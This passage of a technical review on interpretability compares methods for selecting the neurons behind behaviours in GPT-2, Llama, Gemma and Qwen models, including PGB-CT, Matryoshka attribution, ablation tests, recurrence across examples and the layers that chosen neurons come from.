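When a, b1, b2 and c are all fully patched, the slopes are 0.2 for a, 0 for the b neurons and 0.4 for c. A small penalty removes b1 and b2 first. This raises the slope for a to 1.2, because no other neurons now produce its effect, so the small penalty does not remove a. A penalty that starts above 0.2 would remove a along with the b neurons.

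The computation needed for training depends on the number of prompts, not the number of neurons. Thirty passes over 2,873 prompts require about 86,000 prompt evaluations, while patching each of GPT-2 medium's output coordinates in turn requires about 71 million. Each training evaluation involves several runs of the model and a backward pass, so the difference in computation is smaller than these counts suggest, but it is still large.

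Yan and colleagues also tried DCM and found that it often failed to reach the set size they wanted. Many of its mask values stayed between 0 and 1, so rounding them changed the set's effect. Davies and colleagues had found that rounding made little difference, but the two groups used different models, tasks and penalty strengths, so both findings could be right.

### Results on attention heads and the profession prompts

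Attention heads are few enough for a full greedy search, so they can be used to check how close faster methods come to it. Yan and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the best 10% of heads in GPT-2 medium on one gender bias dataset. Choosing heads by their single effects gave an average effect of 0.191 and took 2.8 minutes, while PGB-CT gave 0.203 and took 1.6 minutes. Greedy search gave 0.208 and took about six hours, though it continued until it had chosen 40% of the heads. In this test, PGB-CT achieved most of greedy search's improvement over single effects in a tiny fraction of the time, but even greedy search improved the average effect by less than 10%.

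For output coordinates on the profession prompts, the differences are very large. The baseline is top-k selection by exact effects, in which Yan and colleagues patched every coordinate individually on every prompt and kept those with the highest average effects. This method uses no gradient estimates, so the kind of errors that affect attribution patching can't explain the results. The last two columns convert each score $\ell$ to $\ln(1 + \ell)$, the change in the logit difference that would produce that score if the change were the same on every prompt.

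| Model | Share of coordinates | Top-k score | PGB-CT score | Top-k, log | PGB-CT, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 2.5% | 14.86 | 11.76 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| DistilGPT2 | 5% | 47.23 | 58.33 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-2 small | 2.5% | 30.23 | 47.54 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 5% | 84.71 | 146.40 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 10% | 127.32 | 1,320.25 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-2 small | 15% | 140.80 | 8,654.82 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
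| GPT-2 medium | 2.5% | 61.63 | 1,311.80 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 5% | 103.18 | 68 million | 4.6 | 18.0 |

On GPT-2 medium, the top-k sweep took 17.37 hours and PGB-CT took 0.07 hours (about four minutes). Yan and colleagues do not say whether the PGB-CT time includes trying different values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. On DistilGPT2, a smaller six-layer model, top-k selection did better at 2.5%, so the mask search doesn't always find a better set than the ranking.

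Yan and colleagues didn't compare against a gradient ranking, which would also take minutes, so the speed comparison is less impressive than it looks. Integrated gradients would be a natural gradient baseline, because it handles both of the small cases correctly when all the neurons move together.

The paper also reports scores of up to 21,156 on factual prompts in GPT-2 small. These are hard to interpret because the paper defines the measure for these prompts as the fall in the probability of the right answer, which can't exceed 1. The scores must come from some other measure, perhaps a ratio.

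### How much of this is interaction?

In GPT-2 small, PGB-CT's scores grow almost exponentially as the set of neurons gets larger, but this growth is not evidence that the neurons interact. Yan and colleagues point out the growth and describe the effect of MLP neurons as highly non-linear. Independent neurons would also make the odds grow exponentially, because their contributions to the logit difference add and the odds multiply. The logarithm of the PGB-CT score rises close to a straight line, by 1.1 between 2.5% and 5% of the coordinates, by 2.2 between 5% and 10%, and by 1.9 between 10% and 15%.

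In GPT-2 medium, by contrast, the logarithm goes from 7.2 at 2.5% to 18.0 at 5%. If the neurons were independent and acted similarly on every prompt, doubling the size of the best set could at most double its effect, to 14.4. The extra could come from real interaction, a poor set found by the search at 2.5%, or a few prompts with extreme values. A shift of 26 in the logit difference on one of the 2,873 prompts would bring the average odds ratio to 68 million even if nothing changed on the others. The median effect would help settle this, but Yan and colleagues report only averages.

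The top-k results are better evidence for interaction. Going from 10% to 15% of the coordinates in GPT-2 medium adds about 1,229 coordinates, but the score falls slightly, from 125.45 to 125.03. Yan and colleagues say that about half of all neurons raise the measure, so most of the added coordinates probably have positive effects on their own, yet adding them together doesn't raise the score. Redundancy would explain this, but effects that far down the ranking may also be too small to matter.

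It is also unclear what a score of 68 million means. According to Vig and colleagues, swapping the whole prompt, so that the model reads "man" instead of "nurse", has an average effect of 115.95 in GPT-2 medium. Top-k selection at 5% already gets close to that, at 103.18. PGB-CT's set has more than half a million times the effect of the swap it is supposed to explain. This is possible because some neurons push the odds up when patched and others push them down. Patching only the first kind leaves out the neurons that would offset them, and puts the model in a state that neither prompt would produce.

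The two methods therefore seem to measure different things. The top-k set comes close to reproducing the difference between the two prompts. PGB-CT finds the selection that pushes the odds as far as possible, and its objective, like DCM's first requirement, doesn't keep the result close to the model's normal behaviour. A set that overshoots by this much is weak evidence of where the model represents gender, as is the set's distribution over the layers.

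PGB-CT also risks overfitting, because it adjusts 24,576 mask values using 2,873 prompts, and Yan and colleagues don't describe any separate prompts for testing the result. Since the search can combine neurons freely, it may find combinations that work on those prompts but fail on others. Top-k selection uses the same prompts but has less room to overfit, because it scores each neuron separately. Holding out whole professions would be a stricter test than splitting the prompts randomly. The prompts come from only 169 professions and 17 templates, so after a random split nearly every test prompt would closely resemble some of the training prompts. It would also be better to report the change in the logit difference alongside the odds.

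All these results are for output coordinates, and the gap between top-k selection and a mask search could differ for activation neurons.

### Matryoshka attribution

PGB-CT needs a separate result for each set size. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, from September 2026, Arora and colleagues train a mask that produces a ranking, so that a researcher can choose k afterwards. Each neuron has a score $s_i$, which starts at 0. At every training step, the method draws a random k between 1 and the number of neurons minus 1, and gives each neuron the weight

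$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the weights add up to k. With three neurons that have scores of 2, 0 and −2, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. Every weight rises with k, so larger sets always contain the smaller ones, like the Russian dolls that give the method its name.

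A weight of 1 leaves a neuron unpatched, and a weight of 0 patches it completely. The method then updates the scores to make the logit difference as large as possible. It needs no penalty on the size of the set because k fixes that size.

In this method, the chosen neurons are the ones that keep their original values while everything else changes. PGB-CT does the opposite and patches the chosen neurons. The distinction matters, because the best pair to patch and the best pair to keep are different in both of the small cases:

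| Case | Best pair to patch | Best pair to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | a and c, which change 1.6 | a and b1, which preserve 0.7 |
| Conjunction | d1 and d2, which change 1.0 | d1 and e1, which preserve 1.3 |

In the first case, neuron a needs at least one of the b neurons to pass on its signal, so keeping a and c while patching the b neurons preserves only 0.6. In the second, either early neuron alone preserves the full 1.0, so keeping both is redundant. Top-k selection gave the wrong answer for patching in the first case, but the same answer is right for keeping.

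Arora and colleagues prove that the first training step gives, on average, the same ranking as a version of integrated gradients that puts the most weight on the middle of the path between the two prompts. Later steps can correct that ranking. In the conjunction case, integrated gradients scores d1 and d2 equally and ranks them highest. As training continues, small random differences push one of them ahead. The other then becomes less useful, and e1 can overtake it.

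For their single-neuron comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, they trained the scores for 5,000 steps per task and evaluated them on separate test data. The method had a higher CPR (the area under the faithfulness curve) than any of the methods they compared it with, partly because training maximises nearly the same quantity that CPR measures. Compactness, which gives more weight to small sets, is a harder test. Across single neurons and the other units they tried, the standard version scored either higher than integrated gradients on compactness or slightly lower. When they drew small values of k more often during training, the method beat integrated gradients on compactness but had a lower CPR than the standard version. For someone who wants a few hundred neurons, the method is better than integrated gradients, but probably only modestly.

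A single ranking can't always give the best set at every size. In the conjunction case, the best single neuron to patch is e1, but the best pair leaves it out, so no ranking is right for both k = 1 and k = 2. Arora and colleagues found some evidence that this seldom matters in practice. Two older mask methods, which they trained separately for each set size, also produced nearly nested sets, though the training didn't require it. Running those methods at enough sizes to draw a full curve took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka attribution, and they still did worse.

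The experiments also revealed a problem with using Adam on many neurons. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its size plus a small constant. With the usual tiny constant, a neuron with a negligible gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, so training needs more data to tell them apart. Arora and colleagues raised the constant to 0.01 for single neurons. PGB-CT uses the default, so it may be sensitive to noise in the same way.

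### Searching a shortlist

A slower but simpler option is to pick a shortlist with a gradient method and run a greedy search on it. Choosing 50 coordinates from a shortlist of 1,000 takes about 49,000 measurements. With 200 prompts instead of 2,873, this would take about two and a half hours in GPT-2 medium at the speed of Yan and colleagues' sweep. Every step measures a set directly, so the result doesn't depend on penalties or learning rates. The shortlist should come from integrated gradients with all neurons moving together, because a shortlist of the largest single-neuron effects would leave out pairs like d1 and d2. Even with both on the list, a forward greedy search could miss them, so the search should finish by removing neurons one at a time and checking whether adding discarded ones back in pairs improves the set.

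Another approach is to change the model so that fewer neurons interact. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The researchers then prune the model to isolate the part that performs a given task. This part is often small enough to draw on a whiteboard, down to single neurons, and it applies to the whole task, not just one prompt. However, these models take a lot of compute to train and run for what they can do, and the researchers have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They have early results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but for now anyone studying an existing model still has to search for neurons in the model as it is.

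## Testing the chosen neurons

Ranking neurons or training a mask produces a list of neurons that should change the output when replaced. Researchers can test this in several ways, from patching the neurons on new prompts to measuring the damage to unrelated tasks. Many sets of neurons pass the early tests but fail the later ones.

### Real interventions on held-out prompts

Gradient scores are estimates, so the first test is to patch the chosen neurons on prompts not used to choose them. If patching a high-scoring set barely changes the output even on the original prompts, the scores were wrong. If patching changes the output on the original prompts but not on the new ones, the selection overfitted.

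This test is easy to pass when the new prompts come from the same template. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, selected connections between components of GPT-2 small separately for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, written in several templates. The selected sets fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Neurons could easily depend on the template too, so the held-out prompts should include templates not used in the selection. The 18-neuron agreement circuit of Yao and colleagues failed a test of this kind, losing half its sufficiency when an adverb was placed before the verb.

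The selection may also depend on which prompts were in the dataset. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend checking this with a bootstrap. A researcher draws a new dataset from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and reruns the whole selection on it. This is done many times (100 in their experiments). A neuron that appears in 95 of 100 reruns is a much more reliable finding than one that appears in 55. In their experiments on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, the selected connections changed considerably from rerun to rerun.

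### Removing the set and keeping only the set

To test completeness next, a researcher removes the set. If the behaviour survives, either the chosen neurons don't matter or others can replace them. To test faithfulness, the researcher keeps only the set. If the behaviour disappears, the set lacks something the behaviour needs. A set can pass the first of these tests and fail the second, because removing one essential neuron may be enough to break a behaviour that depends on hundreds.

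Faithfulness scores for single prompts can be extreme even when the error is small, because the score is a ratio. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values tend to occur on prompts where the full model's preference hardly changes. If the preference changes by 0.1 in the full model and by 0.4 with only the chosen set, faithfulness is 4, although the error is only 0.3. The same error on a prompt where the full model's preference changes by 4.0 gives a faithfulness of 1.08. Averaging the changes over the prompts before dividing avoids most of this problem.

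### Random sets of the same size

Removing any few thousand neurons does some damage, so a researcher also needs to compare the result with removing a random set of the same size. The neurons chosen in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) clearly passed this test. Disabling 5,228 neurons linked to grammatical categories, 1.1% of the model's total, changed the part of speech of the next predicted word 41.2% of the time. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it about 3.6% of the time. If the two figures had been close, the first would have been evidence only that disabling this many neurons disrupts the model.

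The chosen set should be compared with many random sets. If its neurons were no different from random ones, it would still do more damage than all $n$ random sets with probability $1/(n+1)$. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) draws its random neurons with five different seeds, so the smallest p-value it could get from this kind of ranking would be 1/6. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) uses 320 random sets, which allows a p-value of 1/321. It tests 16 sets of neurons, each chosen for a different concept, at three points in training. Two of the 16 did more damage than every random set at the first point, after about 4 billion tokens, and eight did at each of the later points.

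The damage from random sets in that experiment had a long tail, because a few of them happened to include neurons that the model relies on heavily. The spread kept growing as the researchers drew more sets, so a statement like "three standard deviations above random" would have depended on the number of draws. Ranking the chosen set among the random ones is safer. It also helps to run the random control separately in each model. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, some models were more sensitive to changes in their last layers, and removing random neurons did more damage in those models too. (Matching the random neurons by layer matters for claims about depth.)

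Removing a set of neurons can also do more damage than removing any of the random sets, even if the chosen set isn't specific to the task being studied. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone" neurons, a small group whose removal makes a model collapse completely. Removing the same number of random neurons, or of neurons with unusually large weights, does far less damage. If a search for agreement neurons picked up a few keystone neurons, removing the set would destroy subject-verb agreement along with everything else the model can do. The set would still pass the comparison with random sets, so the researcher also has to measure the damage to other tasks.

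### Recurrence across examples and damage to other tasks

Li and Subramani, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether the same neurons matter from one example of a task to the next, and whether they matter more for that task than for others. They used six tasks:

- two-digit addition
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- name completion, the task with John and Mary, which the literature calls indirect object identification
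- CopyColors, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a short passage
- ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions

Li and Subramani tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B. For each task, they formed a task set from the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They then zeroed those neurons and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. They did the same for attention heads and whole MLPs.

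If $C_i$ is the selection for example $i$ (its top 10%) and $S$ is the task set, recurrence is the average share of an example's selection that belongs to the task set:

$$\text{recurrence} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Their measure of necessity is calculated by taking the accuracy lost by removing the task set, subtracting the accuracy lost by removing a random set of the same size, and dividing the difference by the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own set is removed, minus the average it loses when another task's set is removed. In the table, recurrence is a median over models and tasks, and the other figures are means.

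| Units and scoring method | Recurrence | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
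| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Heads and MLPs therefore pass the recurrence test but fail the test on other tasks, while neurons do the opposite. The neurons that do recur make up only a few percent of each example's selection, but removing them lowers a task's accuracy by about half, beyond the drop from removing a random set.

At least in Gemma, the high recurrence of heads and MLPs could arise even if the method picked MLPs at random. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs, and the top 10% of its components is 24 units, nearly all of which were MLPs under integrated gradients. If the method picked 24 of the 26 MLPs at random on every example, each MLP would appear in about 92% of the selections, all 26 would enter the task set, and recurrence would be 100%. Two unrelated tasks would also have identical sets. Llama and Qwen have many more attention heads, so this explanation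 doesn't cover their results.

The low figure for neurons is still well above chance. If the 10% of neurons selected for each example were random, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 selections, and recurrence would be close to zero. But the true figure may be lower than the reported one. In Gemma 2 2B, integrated gradients gave an average recurrence of 9.4%, and the average task set of 2,242 neurons is also 9.4% of the 23,962 neurons selected per example. The two percentages should match only if every neuron in the task set appears in every selection, and almost none do. The reported figure may therefore be the size of the task set divided by the size of a selection, which could overstate recurrence by up to a factor of two.

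Specificity is also a matter of degree. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminated all of the accuracy on addition and between 55% and 72% of the accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's neurons still eliminated 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks. Selecting more neurons made the sets less specific, and at the top 30% per example the gaps fell to 18.1 points for integrated gradients and 14.8 for RelP.

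The task sets also differed in size. In Gemma 2 2B, integrated gradients selected about 6,870 neurons for CopyColors and about 170 for ARC Challenge. Ablating a larger set does more damage whatever neurons it contains, so the gap is probably too large for CopyColors and too small for ARC Challenge. Unequal sizes also limit the overlap between sets. Even if all 170 ARC Challenge neurons were in the CopyColors set, the overlap would be only 2.5%. The near-zero overlaps are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the tasks use separate neurons, and the ablation results are better evidence.

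### The name-completion exception

Removing the neurons chosen for name completion left accuracy on that task unchanged. All five models scored 100% on it, so low accuracy can't explain the lack of an effect. Removing the neurons chosen for logical expressions also had little effect overall. Gemma 2 2B had almost no accuracy to lose there, because it got 51% of the held-out expressions right, where guessing would give 50%. But Qwen3 4B got 88% right on the examples used for selection, so low accuracy may not be the whole explanation.

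Li and Subramani investigated this with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy again stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features that recurred across examples. But removing each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence's template, while the features that pick out the name vary between examples.

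This may also be true of neurons, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Their autoencoders decompose the residual stream, which includes the outputs of attention heads, and earlier research on GPT-2 small traced name completion to attention heads. MLP neurons may therefore contribute little to this task. Comparing the effects of removing each example's own neurons and removing random ones would settle the question. The logit difference would be a better measure than accuracy here, because a large difference in favor of "Mary" can shrink considerably without changing the model's answer.

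### Mean ablation and autoencoder features

Li and Subramani repeated the ablations, replacing activations with their means over the counterfactual prompts of the task being tested instead of with zeros. As the table shows, necessity barely changed for neurons and the specificity gaps grew, probably because zeroing any set also causes some general disruption. The conclusion that neurons are more specific than heads and MLPs doesn't depend on using zeros.

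They also repeated the whole study with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. With about 16,000 features per layer, average recurrence was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where recurrence was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of intact accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Necessity was similar on every task. On three tasks they also tried autoencoders with about 65,000 features per layer, and recurrence changed little.

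The feature sets averaged 226 features, about a tenth the size of the neuron sets, because they came from a smaller pool. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of scored features, and only features whose values differ between the two prompts get a score. That leaves about 1,100 to 3,100 features per example, compared with nearly 24,000 neurons. A fair comparison would plot necessity against set size for both features and neurons.

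### Why so few neurons recur

Noisy scores probably explain part of the low recurrence, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it. Noise could put a neuron with the same true effect on every example above the cut-off on some examples and below it on others. Ranks are unstable in the tail, and the top 10% reaches far into it. But the strongest neurons don't recur much more often. When Li and Subramani took only the top 1% per example in Gemma 2 2B, the average task set had about 300 neurons, so recurrence can't have been above about 12%. Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly, by patching each connection in GPT-2 small on name-completion prompts, and the effects still varied widely between prompts. Estimating the effects with gradients added further noise.

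Another possibility is that the model uses different neurons for different content. Adding 47 and 63 may involve neurons for those particular numbers, and a question about magnets may involve different neurons from one about digestion. The differences between tasks fit this explanation. CopyColors and ARC are both multiple-choice tasks with counterfactuals that reorder the answers, but CopyColors asks only about colours, while ARC covers a range of school science. Recurrence was among the highest on CopyColors and very low on ARC. If this explanation is right, low recurrence reflects how the model works, not a flaw in the selection.

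The remaining explanation is that the model spreads each feature over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many features. Whether a neuron is in the top 10% would then depend partly on what else is in the text. Autoencoders are meant to undo this spreading, so their features should recur much more often than neurons. They did for addition, but hardly at all for the two ARC tasks, where feature recurrence was 2% to 5%. The autoencoders may also have missed the relevant features, since they left 6% to 53% of the residual stream's variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

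Several experiments could separate these explanations:

1. Patch every neuron exactly on a few dozen examples and repeat the selection with the true effects. If recurrence rises sharply, noise in the scores was the main cause.
2. Compare examples that share content with examples that share wording. A researcher could score "47 + 63 =" and "forty-seven plus sixty-three equals", then "47 + 63 =" and "28 + 51 =". If the model has neurons for particular numbers, the first pair should have more neurons in common.
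3. Remove the neurons chosen on one example while the model works on another. If the neurons are specific to content, this should do little damage unless the two examples are similar. If the selections differ only because of noise, it should do nearly as much damage as removing the second example's own neurons.
4. Find one weighted combination of neurons on half of the examples and patch only that combination on the rest. If it carries the behaviour across different content while the individual neurons keep changing, the feature is spread out.

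In the second experiment, the counterfactual prompts for both wordings need to make the same change, because the scores depend on what changes. If the counterfactual for "47 + 63 =" changes the 63, the scores will mostly reflect neurons that respond to that number.

### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, also looked for task-specific neurons, in six instruction-tuned models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They tested whether language models are divided in the same way as the human brain, where different networks support language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people. They assigned 46 tasks to these four domains: 8 to language, 20 to formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), and 9 to each of the other two.

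Every task consists of paired prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score MLP activation neurons at the last word piece of the prompt, then added up each neuron's scores over the task's examples. They kept the top 0.1%, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The sets for two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, against 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means a set shared about 23% of its neurons with another set from its own domain and about 6% with a set from elsewhere. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than they would by chance.

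They then patched the neurons chosen for one task while the model performed another. This lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't. (Averaging the supplement's figures for each model gives 23.5 and 2.7.) They left out the case where both tasks are the same, so the result shows that the neurons carry over to related tasks, which Li and Subramani could hardly test with six tasks. The effect varied a lot between domains:

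| Domain of the chosen neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

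These losses depend heavily on the replacement value. In Qwen2.5 32B, the loss within formal reasoning was 32.9 points with counterfactual values, 8.0 with means and 6.2 with zeros. Counterfactual values push the model towards a specific wrong answer, while means and zeros only remove information, so most of the loss with counterfactual values comes from misleading the model. With all three kinds of replacement, losses were still larger within a domain than across domains.

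The separation was also strongest at the top of the ranking. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%.

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which could produce similar neuron sets without any shared reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity. With the best of four similarity measures, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. It separated language from the three kinds of reasoning, but did not separate those three from one another. However, GPT-2 small is hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so an early training checkpoint of one of the large models would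 be a closer comparison.

Shared templates are harder to rule out. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same layout, with two solved examples followed by a third to complete. The scores come from the position just before the answer, where the layout probably matters most. Three of the social tasks also start with two solved examples. If these three share more neurons with the physical tasks than the other social tasks do, the template accounts for part of the result.

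In both studies, neurons chosen for a task mattered more for that task, or for similar ones, than for unrelated tasks. But removing Li and Subramani's sets from Gemma 2 2B cut accuracy on other tasks by more than a quarter, while the loss in the larger models was a few points. Set size probably explains much of the difference, since Li and Subramani removed about 1% of Gemma's neurons on average, and the loss across domains in Qwen2.5 32B rose from 2.0 points to 16.6 as the selection grew from 0.1% to 5%. The larger models may also separate their tasks more cleanly. Running both studies' tasks on the same model with sets of equal size would show which explanation matters more.

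They also seem to disagree about which tasks share neurons. Han and colleagues class both addition and logical expressions as formal reasoning, and their formal tasks had an average overlap of 14.2%, but in the smaller models the neuron sets for these two tasks had little in common. Low accuracy may partly explain this. Four of the five small models got only 57% to 72% of the logical expressions right on the examples used for selection, so there may have been little shared reasoning to find in them. But Qwen3 4B got 88% right, and its two neuron sets also had little in common.

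Han and colleagues did not measure recurrence. They summed scores over all of a task's examples, so a neuron could enter the set by strongly affecting a small fraction of them. Two arithmetic tasks could also share neurons for particular numbers without sharing a general procedure for addition. Their results are therefore compatible with recurrence as low as Li and Subramani found, but nobody has yet shown whether recurrence is equally low in models of this size.

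## Which layers the chosen neurons come from

After choosing a set of neurons, researchers usually count how many are in each layer. These counts mean little unless they are compared with an even spread across layers. A random set would have about 4.2% of its neurons in each layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and about 3.1% in each layer of a 32-layer Llama model. The same layer number can also be at a different relative depth in different models. Layer 10, counting from 0, is the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small but about a third of the way through Llama 8B.

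### Gender bias and variable binding

Yan and colleagues compared two methods for selecting 5% of the MLP output coordinates in GPT-2 medium, using the same profession prompts for both. PGB-CT, which learns a mask over all the coordinates together, selected more from the first layer. Top-k selection, which ranks coordinates by their individual effects, selected more from later layers. They show the shares in a chart but give no percentages. The first layer has 1,024 coordinates, so in principle it could supply most of the 1,229 in either set.

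Letting PGB-CT choose more coordinates would probably not have changed its shares. Its score was 68 million at limits of 5%, 10% and 15%, which suggests it returned the same set each time. Yan and colleagues also chart the shares for GPT-2 small at 15%, where a set can have up to 1,382 coordinates, but they describe no pattern there, so the contrast they describe comes from one model at one set size.

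The first-layer result resembles an older one from Vig and colleagues, who selected neurons in GPT-2 small that were also mostly in the embedding and the first layer. However, they ranked neurons by their individual effects, an approach that led Yan and colleagues to later layers. The two studies used different sizes of GPT-2 and different units, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

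For attention heads, Yan and colleagues were able to add greedy search to the comparison. They used GPT-2 small and WinoBias, a dataset of sentences such as "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she". When each method selected 20% of the heads, or about 28, PGB-CT and greedy search both favoured the first layer and avoided layer 10. PGB-CT shared about 22 heads with greedy search (an overlap score of 0.64) and about 17 with top-k selection (0.44).

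Greedy search also favors the first layer, even though it trains no mask, so this preference is not only a product of PGB-CT's training. The average effect was 0.116 for greedy search, 0.115 for PGB-CT and 0.111 for top-k selection, so sets drawn from different layers can apparently change the output by almost the same amount.

On problems such as "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", PGB-CT chose components from later than the first layer. In LLaMA-13B, which has 40 layers, it chose eight heads in layers 11 to 21 and the MLPs of layers 5 and 6. In LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers, it chose 14 heads in layers 8 to 25, half of them in layers 12 to 15, and the MLP of layer 10.

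How researchers define success can also affect which layers the chosen neurons come from. On this task, Davies and colleagues' set moved from the last third of LLaMA-13B to near the middle when they added their second requirement.

### Six tasks in five models

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* has the broadest comparison, with six tasks in each of five models. For each of the 30 task-model pairs, Li and Subramani chose four sets of units by applying integrated gradients and RelP, each method once to neurons and once to heads and MLPs. As in their other experiments, a unit had to be in the top 10% on at least half of the examples to be included.

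They report the layers as cumulative curves. At each layer, the curve gives the share of the chosen neurons that are in that layer or an earlier one. If the first half of the layers contains 30% of the chosen neurons, the curve is at 0.3 halfway through the model. An even spread would put it at 0.5.

The sets came mostly from later layers, and integrated gradients drew more from early layers than RelP did. In almost every combination, the heads and MLPs chosen by integrated gradients were the earliest of the four sets, and those chosen by RelP were the latest. The neuron sets fell in between. This has two consequences:

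- Switching from heads and MLPs to neurons has opposite effects under the two methods. It moves the set later under integrated gradients and earlier under RelP.
- The choice between the methods makes less difference to the depth of neuron sets than to the depth of sets of heads and MLPs.

Under integrated gradients, the neuron set was earlier in the network than the set of heads and MLPs in only three of the 30 combinations, and two of those were addition in the two Llama models.

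The heads and MLPs chosen in the two Gemma models were the most evenly spread across layers. Under integrated gradients, their cumulative curves differed from an even spread by an average of 0.15 and 0.11 across tasks, compared with 0.28 to 0.31 for the Llama and Qwen models. This result is not very informative about Gemma, because its sets contain nearly all of its MLPs and few heads, which makes an even spread unavoidable.

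The distribution across layers also depends on the cut-off. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of heads and MLPs by integrated gradients, the selection shifted towards earlier layers in every model, except on addition in the Gemma models, where the top 1% lay mostly in the last few layers. The distribution became more even as the cut-off was relaxed. The top 1% is three components per example in the Gemma models, seven in the Llama models and 12 in Qwen3 4B, most of them MLPs. These results are for heads and MLPs, so the highest-ranked neurons may not lie in early layers.

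Li and Subramani also found that 17 components of Llama 3.2 3B appeared in the integrated-gradients sets for all six tasks. These were 14 of the model's 28 MLPs and one attention head in each of layers 4, 9 and 15. The head in layer 4 gave 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of every text, so it probably does little that is specific to any task. The head in layer 15 gave 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt. On addition, 34% went to the digits, and on name completion, 47% went to the names.

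### Facts, truthfulness and refusal

The best-known claim about layers is Meng and colleagues' conclusion that factual recall depends mainly on MLPs in the middle layers. Later researchers often compare their own neuron counts with this conclusion, although the evidence for it came from whole vectors rather than individual neurons and depended on the use of noise.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, found something similar for truthful answers. They gave six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Each prompt offered one true and one false answer, labelled A and B. The selection had four steps:

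1. Keep only the questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Score each neuron with integrated gradients for the probability of the right label, and subtract its score for the wrong label.
3. On one half of the questions, keep the neurons that score above a set share of the maximum on at least 40% of them.
4. On the other half, test whether the average difference in each neuron's scores is reliably above zero.

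The candidates included neurons in attention modules as well as MLPs. Most layers had few or none of the chosen neurons. The largest clusters were in the middle layers, with smaller ones in later layers. Li and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across the models.

Some of these sets are too small to show a detailed layer distribution. The set for Llama 3.1 8B has 37 neurons, just over one per layer, so one neuron changes a layer's share by 2.7 percentage points. OLMo 2 7B has the largest set, with 655 neurons, but it is weak evidence about truthfulness. The model answered only 50.8% of the two-choice questions correctly, about the same as guessing, and zeroing the 655 neurons lowered this to 49.4%. Zeroing them also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to guessing. These neurons seem to be needed for answering multiple-choice questions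 in general.

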